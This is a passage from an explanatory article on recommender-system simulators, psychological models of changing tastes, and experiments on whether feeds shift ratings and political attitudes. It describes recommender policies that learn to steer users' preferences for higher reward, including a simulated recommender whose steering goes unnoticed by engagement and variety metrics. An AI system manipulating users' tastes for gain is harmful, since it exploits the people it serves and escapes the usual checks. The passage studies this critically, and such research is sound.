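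| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer than the live experiment to what happened after launch. This is encouraging, since the networks were trained only on the old policy's logs. But the changes were small, and a forecast of no change in selections would also have fallen within all three intervals.

In another test, the researchers varied how much weight the policy gave to covering a wide range of artists. The simulation ranked three settings in the same order as a large live test. When the researchers split the live data into three smaller experiments, only one gave that order. However, a random ranking of three settings would be right one time in six. The simulation predicted a gain of 2.35% for the best setting, compared with 0.79% in the large live test, although the margins of error were wide enough to cover the difference.

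The simulation's confidence intervals reflect random variation but not errors in the user model. With ten million simulated users, Hsu and colleagues could have produced a very precise but wrong forecast.

They attribute their success to varied training data and new policies that weren't radically different from the old ones. They had an easier problem than the Virtual Taobao team, since they compared a handful of policies instead of letting a learner search freely for the highest simulated score. The simulated newcomers' tastes also stay fixed during sign-up, so this success is no evidence that a simulator can predict how months of recommendations would change someone's tastes.

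### Three models of changing tastes

Most simulators that include changing tastes use rules their designers chose for convenience. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) start instead from three effects that psychologists have studied. They represent a user's tastes as a list of numbers, π, and an item's features as another list, v. The user's rating of the item is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, plus noise.

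*Mere exposure* means that people come to like things as they become familiar. After each recommendation, the user's tastes move a fraction γ of the way towards the item:

π′ = π + γ(v − π).

Suppose Alice's tastes are −0.2 for sport and 0.8 for cooking, γ is 0.1, and the recommender shows a pure sports video with features (1, 0). Her taste for sport becomes −0.2 + 0.1 × 1.2 = −0.08, and her taste for cooking becomes 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.72. After two such videos she slightly likes sport, and after seven she prefers it to cooking. In the model, any video moves her tastes toward its features, even if she dislikes it.

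With these numbers, converting her to sport doesn't increase the recommender's total reward. She already likes cooking, and her rating of cooking videos rises towards 1 as she watches more of them, the same limit as for sport. But if the sports videos have features (1.5, 0), perhaps because they are more exciting, her rating of them starts at −0.3 and rises towards 2.25. Showing only sport then gives a higher total reward than showing only cooking in sessions of at least 15 videos. This is the same trade-off as in the toy calculation at the start, and it arises from an ordinary psychological effect without any rule about manipulation.

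In *operant conditioning*, people repeat what has rewarded them. Curmei and colleagues model this by measuring surprise, which compares each rating with an average of the user's past ratings, weighted towards recent ones. The user's tastes move towards a video that is better than expected and away from one that is worse. (The printed formula for surprise has the opposite sign, probably by mistake.) In simulation, a recommender that always shows the user's current favourite makes her like it more and more until it stops exceeding her expectations. She then gets bored with it and eventually becomes interested in something else. Curmei and colleagues found no such swings in the psychological literature, so they regard this as a prediction to test and possibly a fault in their model.

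*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency for people to return to their usual level of happiness after a change. In the model, tastes move a fraction γ of the way back to a fixed baseline at each step, whatever the recommender shows. Half of an acquired taste is gone after about 69 steps when γ is 0.01, and after about seven when γ is 0.1. A larger γ would therefore give a recommender less time to recover the clicks it gave up to create the taste.

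The three effects can operate together, and the best policy depends on their relative strengths. Curmei and colleagues criticise the model that Carroll and colleagues used, in which people adopt convenient preferences, because nobody had shown that it applies to recommender systems. Curmei and colleagues' own models have a stronger basis in psychology, but they weren't fitted to data from a real platform, so it's unclear how well they describe real users.

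Common measures of quality can miss deliberate steering. In one simulation, a recommender kept pushing users' tastes in whatever direction they had just moved. When the simulation included the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often, this recommender achieved higher engagement and more varied viewing than a standard method, because users kept moving on to new kinds of content. A platform that tracked only engagement and variety would have judged it the better system.

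### Small changes in the laboratory

Experiments on people support some of these effects, but their sizes vary. Curmei and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw pictures of made-up products with different proportions. Each additional exposure raised the attractiveness of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. If feeds work the same way, γ may depend on whether someone is watching a video closely or has it on in the background.

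Other experiments found that repeated or prolonged exposure reduces enjoyment. People's happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell 4.5 points out of 100 over three days. Enjoyment of a song fell 15 points between the ten-second and one-minute marks. A simulator that included only mere exposure would leave out this decline, and a policy trained in it would repeat items too often. These experiments were short, and none of them used a recommender that adapted to the participants.

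Recommendations can also change what people report about their own tastes. In 2013, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues described three laboratory experiments with a few hundred participants in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* Participants saw a predicted rating, which the researchers had sometimes altered, and then rated a television programme or joke themselves. Their ratings moved towards the prediction. For jokes, altering the prediction by one star shifted people's ratings by about a third of a star.

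This is an *anchoring* effect, in which a number people have just seen influences their own estimate. The effect was weaker when participants had reason to think the recommender was unreliable. Each experiment took place in a single sitting, so the results don't show that anyone's taste in television changed permanently. But they do show that ratings in a platform's logs may partly reflect the platform's own earlier predictions. A simulator fitted to those logs would learn the mixture of taste and anchoring as if it were all taste.

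### Field experiments on political attitudes

Attitudes are harder to change than ratings, and most of the evidence comes from politics. In 2018, Bail and colleagues published *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, the study that inspired Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarisation rule. They recruited about 1,650 American Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly, and paid a random selection of them to follow a bot for a month. The bot reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media outlets and others on the opposing side.

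In Bail and colleagues' study, Republicans became more conservative by between 0.11 and 0.59 standard deviations, with the larger estimates for those who followed the account most closely. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The simulated readers in the user tampering experiment respond far more strongly. Eight opposing articles make them about 50% more likely to click articles from their own side, and the effect is the same for left and right. The real participants could have seen around 700 messages, and the study measured their views on policy, not their clicks.

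A 2025 study by Liu, Hu and colleagues, *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, is closer to how recommenders work. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people chose what to watch on a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and recommendations. The researchers made the recommendations either balanced or slanted towards one side. The slant affected what people watched, but the researchers found no consistent effect on participants' policy attitudes. Participants used the site for only one sitting, so the study can't rule out an effect that builds up over months. But the simulated news reader changes within a single session of 30 recommendations, and these experiments don't support such rapid change.

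Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have found effects over longer periods. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days before the 2024 US election. Volunteers who saw fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became about two points colder. The experiment shows that a feed can change people's feelings, but it doesn't show what X's own algorithm had learned to do, because the researchers chose the new order themselves.

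Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's own algorithm in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, published in 2026. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on several issues. For example, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Their party allegiance and their feelings towards the other party didn't change significantly.

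Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. This may help explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes. It also suggests that a shift can last because of the accounts people follow as well as their tastes, a mechanism most simulators leave out.

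X's algorithm raised engagement and changed some opinions, but the change in opinion may have been a side effect of showing conservative posts that already held people's attention. A myopic recommender could produce the same result. Random assignment can show that a feed alters attitudes, but to show that the policy learned to do so for gain, researchers would need to know whether the changed users became more profitable and whether training had rewarded the policy for that. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, they would also need to compare the policy with one trained on users whose opinions can't change, which is possible only in a simulator.
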